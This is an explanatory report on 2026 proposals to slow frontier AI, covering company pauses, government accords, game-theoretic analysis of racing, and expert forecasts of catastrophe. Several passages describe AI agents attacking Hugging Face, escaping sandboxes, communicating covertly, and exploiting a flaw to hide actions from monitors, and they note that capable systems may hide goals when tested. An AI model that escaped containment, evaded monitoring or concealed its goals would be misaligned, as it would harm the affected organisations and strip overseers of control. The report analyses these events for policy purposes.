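The strictest proposal comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that engineers train AI systems without understanding what results, so a superintelligence would almost certainly have goals that nobody intended. It would use up what people need to live in pursuing those goals, and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake, as people do when ordinary technology fails. They therefore want a treaty that bans developing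 superintelligence and puts advanced chips under international monitoring. They suggest that owning more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 should require supervision. If a country broke the rules and ignored warnings, they say, the others should be prepared to destroy its data centre.

Their point about having only one chance is strong, since good behaviour by weaker systems would be little evidence that stronger ones are safe. Their near-certainty is harder to accept. Today's systems sometimes acquire aims that nobody intended, but this doesn't show that every training method will fail. Still, people can support a ban without being nearly certain of disaster, just as nobody would let an airline fly a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing.

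The Future of Life Institute took a similar position in its *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. When the AI Safety Newsletter reported on the statement, more than 50,000 people had signed it, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that it calls for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause of 2023.

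The statement is short enough for people with very different politics to agree on, but it leaves out details a regulator would need. It doesn't specify how much scientific agreement is enough, who would measure it, or how to recognise superintelligence before someone has built it. If the ban covered only the finished system, companies could automate AI research up to the last step.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks for much less. It warns that AI progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing down, because competition prevents each company and country from doing so alone. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI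 endorsed the letter's aim as a company, and argues that it will be too late to prepare once a slowdown is urgent. Shengjia Zhao, a signatory, added that a badly designed slowdown could make things worse.

Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In 2023 he had seen little use in a pause, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development in the summer of 2026 and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. He now believed that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

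He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they could check how it trained its models and whether it kept its promises. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working in their offices in the same way.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need the government's help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back.
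- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with reliable ways to check that everyone kept to it.

Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that it can't overtake the US during a slowdown, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added an outline for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't say whether a pause would be undesirable because China would not join it or undesirable even if everyone joined.

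*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which 22 researchers published on 28 September, proposes measures that would fall mostly to governments. The researchers include Geoffrey Hinton, the chief scientist of OpenAI, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Andrew Barto, with whom Sutton wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). They want auditors inside the leading companies, and they want those companies to report how much of their research they have automated, how fast their models are improving, how they divide their research spending, and where they rely on AI for high-stakes research decisions. They also want governments to have emergency plans ready and to be able to limit the growth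 of capabilities and interrupt dangerous experiments.

Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion is possible but uncertain. According to GovAI's summary of their paper, automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now work on the most advanced models, although a shortage of chips could limit what they achieve. The reporting rules would be useful either way, because the figures companies reported would show whether the feedback between AI progress and AI research was getting stronger. Economists have asked for much the same figures to estimate this feedback, but companies now decide for themselves how much to reveal.

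### What companies and governments did in 2026

Both leading companies stopped some of their work during the summer and autumn:

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced in August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
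| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability and some riskier training tasks | Several weeks |

OpenAI's August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet its own safety standards. Anthropic announced its measures on 31 August, after its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

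The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents succeeded at first. They moved between systems and found ways to communicate that isolation should have prevented, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI repaired the faults and restarted training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October. METR and Redwood Research had meanwhile found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

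These pauses show that a company can stop its most valuable work for safety reasons and survive commercially. But OpenAI's two training pauses totalled only 25 days, while Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. In both cases the company alone decided when to stop and when it was safe to continue. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters. But it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, within weeks of the date it had planned for the earlier model.

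The US government chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its subjects as internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

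Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 3 December officials met the companies and set deadlines. By the end of the year, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models, and a process to ensure its models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. These commitments could make an accident like the one in July less likely, but they don't limit how capable a model may be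 or how fast a company may improve it, so companies would remain free to develop AI in the ways that could lead to a runaway process.

After a summit in September, the United States and China also announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions of the agreement. The main difference is that China calls the subject "AI". In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had started and he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik.

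The channel would need rules that neither country yet has. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. A warning system could keep one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it would not slow AI development in either country. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump and Xi Jinping promised more cooperation on AI when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but announced no breakthrough.

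A few days before that meeting, the US had tightened its restrictions on AI technology for China. The chip controls in Amodei's plan make it safer for the US to slow down first, but they also give China less reason to trust an American proposal for a joint slowdown. According to Romero, the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

### Whether a slowdown could hold

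Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but if both refuse, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose A and B, which could be companies or countries, each choose between holding back and racing. If there is no catastrophe, AI brings benefits worth 100 points. A and B share these equally if they make the same choice, but if only one races, it gets 80 and the other 20. If there is a catastrophe, both get nothing. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if both hold back, 20% if one races and 30% if both race. When both hold back, for example, each can expect 95% of 50, or 47.5.

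| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 47.5, B 47.5 | A 16, B 64 |
| **A races** | A 64, B 16 | A 35, B 35 |

If B holds back, A gets 64 by racing and 47.5 by holding back. If B races, A gets 35 by racing and 16 by holding back. A therefore races in either case, and so does B. They get 35 each, when they could have had 47.5 each if both had held back.

In this table, a catastrophe is no worse than getting nothing. A company that thought only about its profits might see it that way, but people who expected to die in the catastrophe would count it as much worse. The next table uses the same probabilities but counts a catastrophe as a loss of 150 points for each side.

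| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 40, B 40 | A −14, B 34 |
| **A races** | A 34, B −14 | A −10, B −10 |

Now A does best by copying B. If B holds back, A gets 40 by holding back too, which is better than the 34 it would get by racing. If B races, A is still slightly better off racing. This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because neither side would want to break an agreement it expected the other to keep. With these numbers, A should hold back as long as it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that B will. If a catastrophe meant losing more than 190 points, each side would do better to hold back even if the other raced.

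The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the two sides of the dispute misunderstand each other. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely or tolerable sees a dilemma in which promises are worthless, while someone who takes the risk seriously sees mainly a lack of trust. Evidence of danger can therefore turn the dilemma into a problem of trust. After the attack on Hugging Face, Sam Altman, who had been a leading advocate of fast development, said that the industry might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

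Verification could make an agreement hold even in the first table. Suppose A and B agree to hold back, and inspectors have some chance of catching a side that secretly races. If they catch it early, the other side starts racing too, and each gets 35. If they don't, the cheater gets 64. Once the chance of early detection is above about 57%, cheating yields less on average than the 47.5 each side gets by keeping the agreement. The inspections can therefore miss some violations, but they have to be fast. If inspectors discovered 90% of violations but half of those only after the cheater had an unbeatable lead, they would catch just 45% in time, and cheating would again yield more than keeping the agreement.

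Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power. Inspectors can count the chips in one, but from outside they can't tell whether those chips are being used to serve customers or to train the next model. Improvements in algorithms are even harder to observe. This is why Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies before anything else. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let evaluators in, but according to Mowshowitz neither has given them the full access of an employee, since the companies also want to protect their trade secrets. China and the US would have even stronger reasons to keep each other's inspectors out of their laboratories.

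Elon Musk, the head of xAI, suggested that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. It is easy to check whether a company has released a product, but withholding products would protect people only from misuse by customers. It would do little about recursive self-improvement, which takes place inside the company with models the public may never see.

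An agreement also becomes harder to keep as more companies join it. If five companies each have a 90% chance of keeping a voluntary promise, the chance that all five keep it is 59%. A company that broke its promise might be too far behind to matter, but the others could not be sure of that, and each would have an excuse to stop holding back. A law would help by punishing companies that raced and reassuring the rest that their competitors faced the same penalty. But it would bind only companies in the country that passed it, so most proposals for restraint eventually depend on a treaty.

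### The cost of waiting

Andreessen is right that delaying AI can lead to deaths, but rushing it can too. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a fifth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 12 million deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a year's delay would save more lives than were lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.15 percentage points. If AI could prevent every death, that threshold would be about 0.7 points.

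Most people who think extinction is a real possibility would expect a well-used year to achieve that. But the calculation holds only if delay makes AI safer. If careful developers waited while reckless ones caught up, a delay could lead to deaths and also increase the danger. The delay could also be wasted. OpenAI spent its 11 days in September finding and repairing specific faults, but nobody knows how much safer a year of alignment research would make a superintelligence.

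The longer a delay lasts, the more it must reduce the risk of extinction to be justified. If AI could prevent every death, a fifty-year ban would mean three billion deaths, and it would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 37 percentage points to make up for them. Yudkowsky and Soares would say a ban does lower it that much, because they think extinction is nearly certain without one. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could support Amodei's extra year or two but reject a fifty-year ban. But Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, if every possible future life matters equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

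A slowdown would not necessarily delay every benefit either. Doctors and scientists could keep using the systems they already have, and might need years to make full use of them. The delay would affect treatments that only more capable systems could discover. Amodei's father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure. Someone with a similar illness today has much more to lose from a two-year delay than a healthy twenty-year-old, who would benefit from the lower risk for decades.

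## What experts expect and why they disagree

Whether a year's delay is worthwhile depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and experts' estimates range from a fraction of 1% to near certainty. The largest surveys predate the main evidence of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face and METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace.

### Expected dates

AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest round it wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 replies. The researchers answered in December 2024, but the results came out in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2042, compared with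 2047 a year earlier and 2061 in 2016.

AI Impacts also asked when every occupation could be fully automated, and the answer was 2098. The two dates should be close together, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. AI Impacts doesn't know why they are 56 years apart.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it questioned them about AGI, defined as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, for no more than five times the cost. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100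 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median year was 2050. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of this happening by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%. These forecasts are for when panellists will agree that the system exists, which could be years after it appears.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, expect general AI much sooner. In late July 2026, their combined forecast was October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a weaker kind. Metaculus defines each by a list of tests. A system could pass every test on the harder list, which includes assembling a model car, and still be unable to replace a good lawyer.

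| Who answered, and when | Event | Median or combined date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation is open to full automation | 2098 |
| FRI's experts, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| FRI's superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
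| Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | A system passes the harder list of tests | 2032 |

The International AI Safety Report, an evidence review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by many governments, gives a range of possibilities instead of a date. According to its February 2026 edition, by 2030 progress could plausibly slow or level off, continue at the current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. METR's November finding is some evidence for the fast end of that range, though it concerns one company.

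### The chance of an intelligence explosion

The most detailed evidence of what researchers think about an intelligence explosion comes from interviews, which produced no probabilities. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, and nine were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive. Eleven cited limits on computing power. Most therefore accepted that the feedback exists but disagreed about its strength, as the economists do.

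Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often thought it would take new ideas. Company staff said that one argument after another that progress would slow had proved false. Sceptics pointed out that the companies attract believers and need to impress investors. Academics have incentives too, since some feared that colleagues would think them cranks for discussing an intelligence explosion at all. It is hard to say which group is better placed to judge, because the company researchers see results that nobody else sees but spend their days among people who agree with them.

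After the attack on Hugging Face, the publication Cybernews ran a smaller survey of 103 authors of AI papers, between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26% thought recursive self-improvement already existed, another 21% expected it within two years, and 35% thought it would take three to 25 years. The first group can't have meant a runaway process. Cybernews' definition required only that the process could continue with little human involvement, and people may disagree about how much involvement counts as little.

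METR's November report changed some forecasts sharply. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, said he had been seriously wrong to expect much less acceleration in 2026, according to Rodriguez's *AI is now building AI twice as fast*. Greenblatt said the report made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely. Shlegeris put the chance of superintelligence within the next year at about one in three, and thought AI would probably take over if that happened. If "probably" means more than half, he puts the chance that a system built within a year takes over at one in six or higher. Kokotajlo moved his forecast of an explosion to 2027. All three had worried about such an outcome for years, so their reaction is weak evidence of what the rest of the field now expects.

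Many forecasters don't expect an explosion even if AI becomes extremely capable. In June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to suppose that AI progress by 2030 was rapid, which it defined as AI that can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. On that assumption, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, according to *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. An economy growing at 5% doubles in about 14 years. The experts gave a one in ten chance to growth of at least 10%, and at 10% an economy doubles in about seven years. Davidson and Hadshar, by contrast, think robots could initially double in number every year or so. Someone could therefore accept the earliest dates for AGI and still reject the singularity, and surveys of AGI dates would not capture that view.

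### Very bad and very good outcomes

In AI Impacts' survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A year earlier the median had been 5%. Some very high answers raised the mean to 18.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) instead asked about AI killing more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The table's figures for FRI's panel come from its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The last row is from an MIT study that NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes.

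| Who answered | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| FRI's experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 5% |
| FRI's superforecasters, May–June 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2.4% |
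| FRI's experts, May–June 2026 | An AI-driven event causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | Median 62% |
| More than 270 experts, MIT study | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, without further safeguards | 10% |

News reports often list such percentages together, although they refer to different outcomes. A bloodless takeover would count only in the first row. If a pandemic killed a fifth of humanity but people then recovered and kept control, it would count only in the second. The MIT figure includes financial losses that a large company could survive.

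The estimates also depend on how fast AI progresses. FRI's median expert put the chance of its catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress was slow until 2030 and 10% if it was rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

Individual researchers give much higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance to a coin toss, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports. In a November poll of 50 Nordic experts, three mathematics professors put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 at between 60 and 80%. Others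 thought it low, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to say, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Hinton considered 10% within a decade a reasonable estimate but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him.

Most of these people also expect large benefits. With rapid progress, FRI's median expert expected Americans to live to 95 on average by 2100, compared with 79 now and 85 with slow progress. Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would fall from 2.5 million in 2023 to half a million in 2050. Yet the panel expected average life satisfaction, now 5.4 on a scale from 0 to 10, to hardly change. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but about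 half of them gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. People who agree that the risk is real evidently still disagree about policy. In 2024, 34% of researchers wanted AI to develop faster over the next five years, 34% wanted it slower, and 29% preferred the current pace.

### Five questions in one forecast

A single probability that people will lose control of AI obscures much of the disagreement because it combines answers to at least five questions: how fast AI becomes more capable, whether one system or many lead, what goals those systems have, how far hardware and institutions limit them, and whether people can correct mistakes in time.

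The speed of progress is the easiest of these to measure. Companies know how quickly their models improve and how much of the research their agents do, though they publish only part of this information. People can still read the same data differently. METR and FRI ran a pilot survey of eight AI experts and ten superforecasters in 2025 to find out why. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) explains that some people expect automated research to transform the economy, while others doubt the effects would be dramatic.

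Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether a small lead in AI would grow once the leader's AI did most of the research. Nobody can check this, even though anyone can check how far the best model is ahead of its competitors today.

Goals are much harder to measure. Researchers can observe what a system does, and METR learned a lot from the written reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But the more capable a system is, the weaker the evidence from its good behaviour in a test, because it may recognise the test and would have the most reason to hide the most dangerous goals.

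Anyone can check the limits on hardware, such as how long a chip plant takes to build and how many robots factories produce each year. How institutions will act is less certain. FRI's experts gave an even chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. FRI did not count this as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released the models.

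In July, eleven days passed between the first message on the agents' board and the alert that led OpenAI to some of the agents responsible. A company could measure its ability to correct mistakes by secretly planting a misbehaving agent and timing how long its staff took to find and stop it. Doing well in such drills would be necessary for safety but far from sufficient, because the planted agent would not be trying hard to resist.

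Luuk similarly breaks down a catastrophe that unfolds within days or weeks. A superintelligent system must exist, already know enough or learn quickly, use that knowledge to gain control over something dangerous, and then misuse that control. He describes three routes. In the first, the dangerous machinery already exists and is protected only by a password or an approval. In the second, everything happens on computers, where trial and error is fast. The third requires new physical technology, and he thinks slow experiments would prevent a fast catastrophe. People who disagree about whether a takeover could happen overnight may have different routes in mind.

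### Why the totals spread so widely

Suppose that people lose control only if AI becomes far more capable than they are, its goals conflict with theirs, and they fail to correct it in time. The probability that all three happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given both.

| Probability of each step, given the earlier ones | Probability of all three |
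|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001, or 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 0.064, or 6.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.216, or 21.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.729, or 72.9% |

Nobody in this table is certain about any step, yet the highest total is 729 times the lowest. The people in the middle rows differ by only 20 percentage points on each step, but one considers the outcome more than three times as likely as the other does. Even if measurements convinced everybody that the first step had a probability of 50%, the totals could still range from 0.5% to 40.5%.

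In a well-known 2021 estimate, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split an AI catastrophe before 2070 into six steps. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%, and reviewers who used the same model reached different totals, as *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* notes.

Splitting an event into steps can also make it look less likely than it is. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 argument by the statistician Nate Silver that Donald Trump would have to clear six hurdles to win the Republican nomination. With a 50% chance at each, Trump's overall chance came to about 2%, but he won the nomination.

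An unlikely event can happen without proving the forecast wrong, but Silver's method had a weakness. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles is stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%. The same problem arises with AI if each of the three steps above is given a probability of 0.5, for a total of 12.5%. In a world where AI already far surpasses people and opposes them, correcting it may be much harder than it seems today. Raising the last two probabilities to 0.9 brings the total to about 40%.

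People also dislike saying 98% or 99%, so multiplying the probabilities of many steps can give a low result even when every step is nearly certain. Twenty steps at 90% each come to 12%. And the calculation covers only one route. With three independent routes to the same outcome, each with a 12.5% chance, the chance of reaching it by at least one is 33%. The low probability of the exact story in *AI 2027* is therefore poor evidence that people will keep control. It would be equally wrong to assume that another route must exist, so anyone who thinks a list of steps leaves one out should describe it and let others judge how likely it is.

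### The record of past forecasts

In a 2012 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Over a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years after making their prediction. The experts' predictions contradicted one another, and Armstrong and Sotala could not distinguish them from those of non-experts or from old predictions that had already failed. AI Impacts' answer of 2042 was 18 years ahead when the researchers gave it, so it falls in the same 15-to-25-year range, which is a reason to doubt it.

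The newer surveys look better than those old predictions in one respect, because the expected date has stopped moving later. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), a reissue of a survey from 2012 and 2013, found that the median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. Researchers surveyed more than a decade later named a year near the start of that range. The forecasts are therefore fairly stable, but nobody will know for years whether they are accurate.

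Forecasts of particular abilities are easier to check, and many have been too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked how likely AI was to reach the gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this 2.3% and experts 8.6% (FRI 2025), and AI systems did it in July 2025. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI also did better on hard programming problems than most of the panel had expected in the short term. In spring 2026 the panel's experts predicted that by the end of the year an AI system would manage 80% of software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos at 3.1 hours.

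The panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The median expert gave this 60%, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave no more than 30%. By November 2026, Rodriguez was writing that AI was solving such problems.

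These misses are a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident that AI will not soon pass a given test, but a weaker reason to expect an explosion, since a system can pass a test long before it changes the economy. Some forecasters have also erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo, for example, expected faster progress in 2025 than there was. FRI's experts had been too cautious, but over nine months their average forecast of AI's importance to society in 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale.

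Survey results also depend on who replies. About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its latest round did. When Grace (2024) presented the previous round in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not bother to open such a survey. If those who answered gave a mean of 18% and the other 90% would have given 5%, the mean for everyone contacted would be about 6%. Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the surveys are. In 2023 most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but the worried members of each group may still have been more likely to answer.

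AI Impacts also thinks its sample contains too few people from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. Palisade Research, which campaigns on AI risk, found Irving and the other company researchers it interviewed through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that safety staff are over-represented among them.

Even careful organisations can misread survey answers. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its panel what share of panellists would eventually choose the rapid scenario as the best description of AI in 2030. The average answer was 23%, which FRI first reported as the probability of rapid progress. But someone who was sure that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. According to a comment on FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, FRI corrected its report after readers pointed out the error.

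Debate doesn't seem to resolve the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute had forecasters who were worried about AI discuss it with sceptics, and neither group changed its mind much. Their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart. Few events in the next several years would prove either side wrong. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute's report, found that learning the answer to one of the best short-term questions would have closed the gap by only about one point. The groups disagreed mainly about this century. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, and the worried group gave 40%.

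### Deciding without an agreed probability

Many decisions don't require an agreed probability. Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of an AI accident that costs $100 billion. Someone who puts that chance at 10% should be willing to pay up to $5 billion for the safeguard, and someone who puts it at 1% should pay up to $500 million. If it costs $300 million, both should want it. A government can therefore calculate the probability below which a measure would be a waste of money, then check whether any serious forecaster's estimate is that low. This method doesn't settle whether to adopt a measure as costly as a fifty-year ban on more capable AI, because forecasters' estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

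Measures that take little effort and improve the estimates are the easiest to justify. Almost all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured transparency, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research. They were split on "red lines", limits that trigger a strong response from companies or governments when crossed. One feared that a limit would hold back useful work if it came too early and be useless if it came too late. Another observed that the more precisely a government defines a limit, the less it has to do with the danger people worry about. For example, a benchmark score is easy to check, but no score marks the point at which people lose control.

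A government can reduce this difficulty by planning modest responses to imprecise signs. If a company's rate of progress appears to have risen by half, the government might send in auditors, which does little harm if the alarm is false. It could reserve a forced pause for stronger evidence, such as agents that repeatedly evade the company's monitoring. It should prepare both responses in advance, since some forecasters think it could have less than a year to do so.

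It also makes sense to spend some money on keeping the ability to change course. A tax office that hands its decisions to AI could keep a tenth of the cases for human staff. This would waste some salaries if the sceptics are right, but the office would still have people who know how to do the work if they are wrong.
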